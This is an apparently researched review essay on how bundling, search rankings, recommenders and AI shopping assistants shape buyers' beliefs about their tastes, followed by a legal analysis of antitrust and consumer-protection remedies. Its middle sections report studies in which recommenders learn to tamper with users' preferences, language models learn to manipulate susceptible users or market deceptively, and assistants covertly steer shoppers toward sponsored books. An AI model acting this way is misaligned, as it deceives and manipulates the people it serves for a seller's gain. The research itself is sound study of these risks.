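The site had no shopping cart, and its payment page repeated information shoppers had already seen. Even so, shoppers who reached that page left without paying 59 per cent of the time. Many returned to it after choosing a different phone, and on average the phones they chose got cheaper with each attempt. The phones' other features showed no such trend once the researchers accounted for their correlation with price.

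Klein and colleagues infer that shoppers learn at the checkout how much they care about money. They estimate that people underestimate their own sensitivity to price by 29.8 per cent before they first reach the payment page, and by 19 per cent after two visits. Zeyveld's model rules out this kind of systematic mistake, in which most people are wrong in the same direction.

But the same clicks could have another cause. Klein and colleagues cite research on the "pain of paying", the discomfort people feel when they spend money. If the payment page causes that discomfort, shoppers may become more sensitive to price there without having been wrong before. The estimates depend on the later attitude being the true one, and the clicks alone aren't enough to establish that. Some people may also have left to compare prices on other sites.

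The choice affects the researchers' conclusions about one-click purchasing, which lets people buy without stopping at a payment page. In their simulations, it raises the site's revenue and keeps customers who would have left. It also harms people who would have bought a phone anyway, because they stop searching too soon. Once more than half of shoppers use it, the average buyer's satisfaction falls by 5 to 9 per cent. If the payment page only causes passing discomfort, some of that loss isn't real. If Klein and colleagues are right, a seller can profit from what buyers don't know about themselves by removing a chance to reconsider, without choosing any goods for them.

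### Platforms that tilt exposure

There is much better evidence that platforms influence what people see. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the order of search results affects clicks. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged their results. The extension covered about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared above it, the loss was 66 per cent.

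Some platforms use this power to favour their own products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded what a panel of shoppers saw when they searched Amazon. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than products that looked similar in the researchers' data. The advantage was 30 to 60 per cent as large as the one Amazon gives to sponsored products. This advantage could partly reflect qualities that Amazon can measure but the researchers couldn't, such as how often customers return an item.

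The practice may have changed since. MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* reports research showing that Amazon's products began disappearing from its search results in 2023, as scrutiny from European and US regulators increased.

Zeyveld reports that Chen and Tsai (2024) found that Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" suggestions favour products Amazon sells itself over those of other sellers. Of the practices researchers have measured on live platforms, these suggestions are the closest to the bundles in the central model. But many suggested pairs, such as a camera and a memory card, are easy to judge separately, and buyers can still buy one item alone.

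Sellers can influence which products buyers encounter even without a website. *Demand steering through the smokescreen of stockouts* (Casas, Martinez-Jerez and Perrone, 2024) studied cigarette vending machines that recorded both the brands people tried to buy and the brands they got. Retailers put less effort into restocking low-margin brands, and smokers bought more profitable ones instead. These stockouts were partly a choice, unlike the accidental ones at the supermarket. They could also be profitable without smokers learning to like a new brand. Most smokers presumably know which brand they like, and the retailer gains as soon as they settle for a more profitable one.

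### From what people see to what they believe

None of these platform studies shows that buyers ended up with false beliefs about their tastes. A person may click on the top result to save time, buy what it offers, and judge it correctly. Learning is especially hard to detect in the search experiment because the extension chose a new arrangement for each search, so no volunteer saw results that favored the same websites for long enough to change their opinion of one.

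To detect distorted learning, researchers would have to assign people rather than searches to different rankings, keep the rankings in place for months, and then show everyone the same neutral page. If people who had seen more of Amazon's brands still bought more of them, exposure would have had a lasting effect. Asking people what they expect from each brand before and after would help distinguish a changed belief from a habit.

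A later field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay offers partial evidence. Their browser extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, *Self-Preferencing and Consumer Welfare*, removing the brands lowered consumer surplus, by more than 10 per cent in some product categories and much less in others. Moving them down the page did not make shoppers better off, because some particularly like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

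This counts against the idea that a tilted ranking must hurt buyers. But the experiment measured short-run effects and took shoppers' present tastes as given. Some may like Amazon's brands because years of prominent placement led them to try those brands rather than others. If they would have liked a rival's batteries just as much, a calculation based on their current choices wouldn't show what they had missed.

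### Personal recommendations and popular ones

A personalised ranking can serve buyers better than a uniform one even if it gives some weight to the seller's profit. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) studied a field experiment in which a large online retailer compared personalised rankings with a single ranking based on bestsellers. Zeyveld reports that the personalised rankings gave shoppers more surplus, even though their algorithm took the retailer's margins into account.

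The result fits the ice cream simulation, where the store made more money by offering people what they wanted. Shoppers gained more from better matches than they lost from the ranking's tilt towards profit. The tilt may still have harmed them, because the comparison was with a bestseller list, not with a personalised ranking that ignored margins. The result also doesn't show what shoppers learned, since they could get more surplus from today's purchase and still never find out about something better.

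Bestseller lists are the usual example of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour popular items more than each user's taste would justify. In theory, buyers learn the least from popular combinations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) describes a Spotify experiment suggesting that personalised recommendations may narrow experience too. About 900,000 users received podcast recommendations. Some got podcasts chosen to match the music they listened to, and the rest got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background.

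Compared with a list of popular podcasts, personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29 per cent. They also made each person's listening about 12 per cent less diverse, while listening across all users became about 6 per cent more diverse. The popular list therefore gave each listener more variety, even though everyone saw much the same list. For someone working out their own tastes, the variety that matters is in their own listening. A platform that stops promoting hits may therefore show people less that is unfamiliar to them, though the experiment didn't measure whether listeners on either list understood their tastes better.

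### Brands that people bring with them

The longest record of how past exposure affects purchases comes from people who moved. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) combined the grocery purchases of tens of thousands of American households with information about where their members had lived. The leading brand in a category often differs between regions, so someone who moves to a new region faces the same shops and prices as their new neighbours but has a different history of exposure to brands.

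As soon as migrants moved, about 60 per cent of the difference between their old and new regions disappeared from their purchases. What local shops stocked, charged and promoted thus mattered more than migrants' past. The remaining 40 per cent took more than twenty years to shrink by half, and traces were still detectable fifty years after a move.

Learning from trials can't easily explain such slow change. A migrant who bought the local coffee a few times would soon know whether they liked it, particularly if Zeyveld is right that one purchase is enough. Perhaps many never buy it because they expect to prefer the brand they know, like the person who avoided celeriac. Or years of drinking one coffee may have given them a taste for it, in which case staying with the old brand is no mistake.

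A seller who reaches people early benefits under either explanation, and Bronnenberg and colleagues find that such brand preferences can protect established firms from new rivals for decades. Whether buyers lose depends on which explanation is right. Giving recent migrants free packets of the local brand of coffee would help show which it is. Those who had merely avoided it should switch to it within weeks, while those with a formed taste should go back to the coffee they grew up with.

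## What simulated users and tests of AI shopping assistants show

Many platforms train a program to choose what each person sees in order to bring in clicks, viewing time or sales. The program can change people's preferences even if nobody at the company intends it to. Researchers first showed this with simulated users, and have since tested recommenders and AI shopping assistants on real people.

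### How training can reward changing the user

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. A recommender trained this way can learn to change its users.

1. The recommender shows an item, and earns a reward if the user clicks or buys.
2. What the user has seen affects what they click on or buy later.
3. Training adds up the rewards over many rounds and strengthens the sequences of items that earned the most.
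4. Some sequences earn more because they changed the user, so training strengthens those too.

Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys them, which raises their chance of clicking on any later left-wing article by 5 percentage points, up to 75 per cent. A recommender that shows thirty left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. One that shows seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones gets about 18.

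Showing the first right-wing article loses the recommender 0.3 clicks but adds 0.05 clicks for every left-wing article that follows, so it increases total clicks only if more than six follow. A recommender trained only to get the next click would never show one. The café made a similar sacrifice when it first offered a bundle that protected the customer's opinion of coffee, but that customer's tastes stayed fixed. A recommender that records only clicks gets the same reward whether it has changed a belief, a taste or a mood.

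### Simulations from 2020 to 2022

The papers that established this idea are now mainly of historical interest. Their results depend on simulated users' reactions that the researchers wrote themselves.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an incentive to change users may have no effect until someone changes the training method. In one test, a program chose repeatedly between gaining 0.5 now and gaining 1 in the next round. When the researchers trained it to maximize only its present reward, it took the 0.5, as intended. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often gave up the 0.5, although the reward had not changed.

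In the simulated news service, users always grew more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and those who liked the topic came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. Moving each program to different users before it could benefit from having changed the old ones solved the problem in the simple test, but not in the news service.

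*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) assumes that people react against articles they disagree with, as in the example above. (The example's click rates, thirty rounds and upper limit come from the paper, but the 5 points are only for illustration.) Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying a user's side, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the rest showing articles from the user's own side, which the user now wanted even more. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because nothing it showed would have made that user click more.

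Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering", and count a recommender as exploiting it only if it would have learned to recommend something else had its recommendations not affected users. A simple policy that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though it was hardly needed. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little by avoiding such a policy.

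*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who shift their preferences towards ones they expect the recommender to satisfy, while keeping some attachment to their present ones. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, and so easier to please. The table shows how much users valued their choices, judged by three sets of preferences.

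| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. The penalty includes all three standards in the reward. This reduces engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but a company might not accept.

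These standards resemble the choice between January's and June's tastes in the olive example, and the penalty has the same difficulty. A service that helped someone discover that they like olives would score badly by their initial preferences, just like one that gave them a new taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method will penalize some harmless changes. They also say they set up the simulation so that long-run training would lead to manipulation.

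Later work has kept the idea of a penalty but has not found a definitive standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible goals for a system that can influence what people want. Each one either fails to prevent undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences in one step and in total, relative to a baseline. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the right choice depends on culture and the person's stage of development.

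### Recommenders and real people

Real people can ignore recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) shows mathematically that the large drift in opinions in some earlier models came from assuming that users always click. Users who click less as their opinions move can keep the drift within a limit they choose. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), this strategy also helps someone whose friends all remain passive.

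Language models can now simulate users, but the problem of assumed behavior remains. In *SimUSER* (2025), fifty simulated viewers whose recommender offered only action and horror films came to rate those genres higher, especially after twenty pages of recommendations. The language model may have been reproducing what people write about familiarity, and the paper calls for further validation.

Platforms also differ in how far ahead their recommenders optimise. YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender counted rewards over only 4 to 10 hours and changed watch time by less than 1 per cent, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). That is long enough to affect an evening's viewing, but it provides little reward for cultivating a taste over months. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system, used in several parts of the app, that predicts on how many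 of the next 60 days a listener will return to an item. Its designers wanted to encourage lasting listening habits.

The largest relevant test on real people gives little sign that a feed quickly changes what they want. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalized feeds of two million users of an Indian video platform with random posts and left the feeds of another six million unchanged. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer posts attacking minorities, but were 18 per cent more likely to share the ones they saw. A survey afterwards found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points.

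Hostility towards a minority is probably more deeply held than a taste for a podcast, and a month is a short time. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments with slanted YouTube recommendations, which also tested only brief exposure. Effects can grow for much longer. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that when the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

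Kalra's experiment also raises a problem for Carroll and colleagues' penalty, which uses random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. Users spent 35 per cent less time on the Indian platform when its recommendations were random, and those most interested in hateful posts reported spending more time on other apps. Those apps may have their own recommenders, so random recommendations may be a poor guide to how people would develop without one.

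Even a lasting change in what people watch doesn't show that their tastes have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged users of a video platform to go to sleep. Users randomly chosen to receive the videos spent 14.75 per cent more time on the platform late at night, and their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

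Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The campaign revealed that these users liked such videos, and the recommender then showed them more. If so, the recommender discovered the users' preferences, which may not have changed. The researchers support this with records of how feeds changed after the campaign, but they didn't measure anyone's tastes directly.

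### Assistants that choose the options and explain them

A language model can also earn rewards through what it tells people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. When only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and treat the rest properly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to sell to simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

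The best evidence on real shoppers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or an assistant running one of five language models. They randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Each group had about 400 people.

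| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

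Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion was given a zero, and most people scored zero. Only 22 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuasive assistant thought it was biased, though those who did usually identified the right books. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) reported an earlier experiment that also found AI could shift choices unnoticed.

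What the assistant wrote affected people's choices far more than the order in which it listed the books. When a neutral assistant listed sponsored books first, people chose them more often than random choice would predict, but not clearly more often than people using the search page. When the assistant tried to persuade people, the share choosing sponsored books rose by another 34 percentage points. The neutral assistant still showed the other books, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an assistant left rivals out, which shoppers would find even harder to notice.

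The persuasive assistants wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached warnings or caveats to the alternatives. Conversations with more of these caveats and flatter descriptions of the alternatives were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation. If the tactics did influence choices, they could also affect later learning, because readers who are wrongly told that a book is dull may never open it, whereas reading an overpraised book may correct the mistake.

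The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, though the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, so differences between the participants could have affected the comparison. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the assistant's arguments. Labels can still hurt a platform, since Qin and colleagues found in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) that disclosing an advertisement for a product people were looking for made them trust the AI less.

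Shoppers may do better by changing what they ask for. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a short request removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve language models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The tests involved no human shoppers, who would have to know to make the request.

After choosing, participants in the book experiment could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants produced real conviction. But the decision shows how much people expected to like the book (their estimated preferences, in the central model), so someone whom the assistant had led to overvalue a book would have kept it too.

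When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the group that had used the search page. So roughly one in seven people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book changed their minds.

People also act on what ordinary assistants recommend. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. When an assistant recommended a brand that a person had shown no recent interest in, the person searched for it within a week in 7.2 per cent of cases, compared with 2.9 per cent in similar earlier weeks. The share who visited a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. Searches for similar brands that the assistant hadn't named barely changed.

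This suggests that assistants affect which brands people consider, but the study was not an experiment and didn't observe purchases. Some people may already have had the brand in mind when they asked. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement, and they don't disclose how many people they studied.

### When the assistant does the buying

An assistant that buys on its user's behalf, usually called an agent, could in principle consider more products than a person would. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shopper who, without AI, compares two products on a platform. An AI assistant also offers two products, but one may come from outside the platform, while an agent compares every product. The model assumes that the AI knows exactly what each product is worth to the shopper.

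Tests of actual agents give less reason for confidence. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most agents contacted only a few of the businesses available, even when they had more to choose from, and tended to accept early offers. When agents received a hundred search results instead of three, the value they obtained for their users fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

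Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, sent agents to a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. GPT-4.1 was 2.8 times as likely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.4 times as likely. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found that superficial cues easily changed what agents chose.

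Unlike the book buyers, these agents were clearly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". Disclosure may therefore work better when an agent reads it for the buyer, though sellers can look for other ways to influence the agent. When Allouah and colleagues let another AI rewrite a product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent.

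Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the exact figures are out of date. Replacing a model can also change demand. For example, after an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from picking products in the bottom row more often to picking those in the top row more often, which shifted sales between products.

Some agents repeatedly chose the same few products and never bought certain brands of stapler. They were told to shop for a typical person, so agents that know their users might choose more varied products. But if an agent judges its user's tastes by past purchases, it may keep buying what the user already knows. The user would still learn from each product that arrived, as Zeyveld's shoppers did from substitutes, but wouldn't see the alternatives that might have made them curious. Nobody seems to have tested this with real households.

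### What happens after the purchase

Because of practical problems, the researchers in the book experiment eventually paid participants the price of their book instead of delivering it, so the experiment ended before anyone read one. It therefore shows that an assistant can change a purchase, but not that it can change what buyers later believe about their own tastes. The tests of purchasing agents can't show this either, since they had no human buyers.

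Some evidence suggests that using AI changes how people feel about using it again. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the change may have been temporary. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a language model over repeated sessions and told it more about themselves. A shopping assistant that gained this kind of trust would also learn more about what its users like and what they get wrong.

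Trust may even affect how people judge a product after trying it. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw a prediction of whether they would like a song, then listened to the song and rated it. The predictions changed their ratings, and a prediction that they would dislike a song lowered its rating more when they trusted the system. As with the rating on the café's sign, the predictions may have changed how much people liked the songs, or only how they rated them.

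## What the law reaches, and which remedies fit

Consumer law mostly concerns what sellers say, what they charge and how much they pressure buyers. A café that sells coffee and pastry only as a set, so that a customer never judges the coffee alone, may break none of these rules. Competition law comes closer to covering this, because authorities can use it to examine whether a powerful firm has kept buyers away from its rivals, as they did with Microsoft's web browser and later Google's search engine.

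### The browser that came with Windows

In the mid-1990s Netscape Navigator was the leading web browser. Microsoft began including its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no extra charge, and stopped computer makers from removing it. A US trial court found in 1999 that most people got their browser with a new computer or an internet subscription, tended to use whichever was at hand, and then saw little reason to switch. Rivals had no good way round this. People used fewer than 2 per cent of the free software discs that companies sent out in bulk. The Microsoft executive James Allchin had written, in an email quoted by FindLaw, that Windows 98 must do so well with computer makers that "Netscape never gets a chance on these systems".

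These findings concern exposure, but the court was mainly worried about competition between operating systems. Other programs could run on top of Navigator on any kind of computer, so a successful Navigator might have made Windows less necessary. The court did not find that Explorer's users misjudged Navigator or credited Explorer with what they liked about Windows, though Della Lena and colleagues interpret the case roughly that way. By late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred Explorer as preferred Navigator, so people who never tried Navigator may have missed little.

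In Scoop's *Conclusions of Law* (2000), the court held that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly and illegally tied its Internet Explorer browser to Windows. In 2001, an appeals court upheld most of the monopoly ruling, including parts about Microsoft making Explorer hard to remove. It sent the tying claim back for the lower court to weigh the harms and benefits more fully, but the government then dropped that claim.

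The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) draws on a survey of 1,000 consumers in each of eight countries. Half of Windows users had never downloaded a browser. Among those who had downloaded one no more than once, 55 per cent saw no need to and 31 per cent didn't know how. About 62 per cent of Windows users felt too poorly informed to compare browsers. The Commission's preliminary view was that Internet Explorer kept its lead without being better than its main competitors. But people can feel uninformed without being wrong, and the survey couldn't show how many would have preferred another browser after using it.

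The Commission never made a final finding of abuse, because Microsoft offered commitments without admitting abuse. The main commitment was a choice screen, which offered Windows users with Explorer as their default a choice of up to twelve browsers. Most of the firms and groups the Commission consulted worried that the order of the list would sway users, and some complained that nobody would monitor Microsoft's compliance.

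The second worry proved justified. EUbusiness reports that the screen was missing from one version of Windows from May 2011 to July 2012, so 15 million people never saw it. The European Commission (2013) called such failures "a very serious infringement". It fined Microsoft €561 million (Lexgo, *The Commission fines Microsoft 561 million for breaching commitments*), about €37 for each person who missed the screen.

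### Paying to be the default

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that accompany it. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) quotes the court's findings, though as one party's account. The court found that being the default search engine on a device is by far the best way to reach users. Many people don't know that they have a default or can change it. About half of US searches went through defaults covered by Google's exclusive deals. Google paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs.

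The court held that this harmed competition largely by depriving rivals of data. Search engines learn from what people type and click, so an engine with more users can give better results and attract still more users. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, an amount Microsoft would have needed over 17 years to collect.

Allcott and colleagues put more weight on what users fail to learn. In their view, Google's default status in its Chrome browser matters because it keeps people from trying Bing and learning that it is better than they think. They estimate, speculatively, that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. If they are right, sharing data addresses the smaller problem. Two of them, Allcott and Gentzkow, have filed a brief in the appeal.

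The trial court chose its remedies in September 2025 and entered judgment that December. It banned exclusive deals, limited default contracts to one year, and ordered Google to share some data and supply search results to competitors. But it let Google keep paying to be the default. The judge acknowledged that browser and phone makers would probably stay with Google because it could pay them most. He feared that a ban on payments would hurt those firms and perhaps their customers. He hoped that AI products would bring competition, and left open a later ban.

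In a brief supporting the government, Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars (2026) argue that paying for defaults shuts out rivals as effectively as exclusive contracts did. Suppose Google earns 100 if no rival becomes established and 50 if one does, and the rival would then earn 30. The rival can bid at most 30 for the default, while Google will pay up to 50 to keep it. A monopoly usually earns more than two competitors do together, so the monopolist can usually outbid a newcomer, even one with a good product.

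Their alternative, "Pay for Half", would let Google buy the default on only some devices. If this made Bing the default on a random half of the computers that now default to Google, Allcott and colleagues' model would imply an average loss of about $36 per person per year, half the loss from making Bing the default everywhere. People could avoid some of this loss by buying a device that came with Google as the default. A complete ban on payments might not expose anyone to Bing, because device makers could keep Google as the default without being paid.

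Both sides have appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it served their users best and would earn them the most. The federal government and the states want the payments banned. The government filed its final response brief on 21 October 2026, and both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

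### Unfairness without a lie

Competition law of this kind applies only to firms with great market power. For other sellers, the main European law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. Under its general clause, a practice is also unfair if it falls short of the care that consumers can expect from an honest trader and is likely to impair the average consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that they buy something they otherwise wouldn't.

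The café's set might break the general clause, but a regulator would struggle to prove it. The customer pays what the set is worth and is harmed only later, when they overpay for a coffee. The regulator would have to show what the customer would have known by then if the café had sold the two separately.

The UK has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to decide consumer cases itself and fine firms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. These powers make enforcement easier, but the café's conduct is as hard to classify as before.

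US law may fit better. Even if a seller hasn't lied, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss can count as substantial if it affects enough people. Correcting beliefs about Bing, for example, would be worth 32 cents a year to the average person in the simulations, or $32 million for every 100 million people. But the café's customers can avoid the harm if they can order coffee without the rest of the set, and the set's convenience counts as a benefit.

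Another European rule helps buyers act on what they have learned by usually giving online shoppers 14 days to return goods for a refund. The right excludes food that spoils, and buyers generally give it up when they start streaming a film, so it is weakest for products that people can judge only by using them up.

### Rankings and recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms that carry other people's content or offers, so it doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own stock. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those criteria. If profit margin is among the most important criteria, the platform has to disclose that. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

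Neither article limits what a platform may show. Under Article 27, a platform can tell listeners why a song appeared, but it needn't tell them what kinds of music they have never heard. Article 38 makes it harder to predict an individual's mistakes, but only for people who choose recommendations that don't use profiling. They may get a list of popular items instead. Such a list gave Spotify's listeners more variety but served the online retailer's customers less well than a personalised ranking.

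The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from other firms. This ban covers Amazon's promotion of its own batteries, but it is much less clear that the ban covers a platform that promotes whichever outside product pays it the highest commission.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban was meant for more serious cases than grocery shopping. Paying a few cents more for a cup of coffee is unlikely to count as significant harm, though the ban might cover a shopping assistant that talked someone into a ruinous loan.

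### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for online selling. In early December it is still a proposal. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after the law came into force.

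Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it covers only platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. Article 10 could apply to a website that sells coffee only with a pastry, if a court accepted that choosing what to offer is part of designing an interface. The Commission could also add designs to a list of banned ones without going back to the legislature, for example if researchers showed that a specific way of bundling or ranking kept buyers misinformed.

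The rule on personalised prices is much narrower. It would apply only where harm is reasonably likely and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or is vulnerable, for example because of disability, credulity or serious misfortune. The seller in the central model could still charge most adults whatever they wrongly think a bundle is worth. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people well enough where AI agents and personalised prices are concerned.

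### Matching the remedy to the problem

A remedy for inattention may not help a buyer who holds a false belief. The table lists the problem each remedy addresses and the drawbacks it might have for buyers.

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Possible cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Profit from steering, if buyers discount what the seller promotes | Time and attention |
| Choice screen | Profit from people who never reconsider a default | A few clicks |
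| Trial before choice | False beliefs about an untried rival | Time spent with a product they like less |
| Unbundled trials | Confusion about which good in a bundle they enjoyed | Losing a bundle they wanted, if the rule goes too far |
| Required variety | Beliefs drawn from narrow experience | Worse recommendations today |
| Audits of exposure | None directly, but they help to detect steering | Privacy risks and higher prices |
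| Limits on defaults | The seller's power to buy or impose exposure | A worse starting product, dearer devices |

The evidence for *disclosure* as a remedy is weak when people, rather than AI agents, do the choosing. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose. A label shows buyers that the seller has a motive, but they still don't know what they would like better. A more useful notice might read "you have never bought this coffee on its own", though nobody seems to have tested one. Labels did work on AI shopping agents, which tended to avoid sponsored products.

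*Choice screens* prompt people to choose before they have learned anything new. ProMarket, which published an article by the Bing researchers, reports that Europe's choice screens reduced Google's market share by less than two percentage points. This agrees with the researchers' own experiment and simulations. Because the screens are cheap, they may still be worth having for people who end up with a default they dislike.

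*Trial before choice* has the best evidence. Allcott and colleagues found that after two weeks with Bing, the payment the median Chrome user would need to use it for another two weeks fell only from $3.20 to $2.99. Market shares moved much more, because many people were nearly indifferent. In the ProMarket article, the researchers suggest barring monopolists from buying defaults and then showing everyone a choice screen after a learning period. Since the simulated gain to users is tiny and could turn into a loss, the case for this remedy rests mainly on the benefits of stronger competition.

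The remedy of *unbundled trials* follows directly from the central model, but no experiment has tested it. In the café example, buying a single coffee alone is enough to start correcting the customer's error. A rule could therefore let the café keep selling its set as long as it also sold each item separately at a reasonable price. Banning bundles altogether would be a mistake. In the earlier software example, a ban would leave each customer with one program instead of two and eliminate 80 in value without making either customer better off.

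*Required variety* is hard to write into a rule because buyers learn most from bundles that break up familiar combinations, and fifty different action films with the same two stars wouldn't do that. How much buyers lose by trying unfamiliar things depends on the product. In the supermarket simulation, shoppers steered towards unfamiliar ice cream lost far more on the day than they gained from what they learned. Listeners would lose much less under a modest rule for playlists, because they can skip an unfamiliar song after ten seconds.

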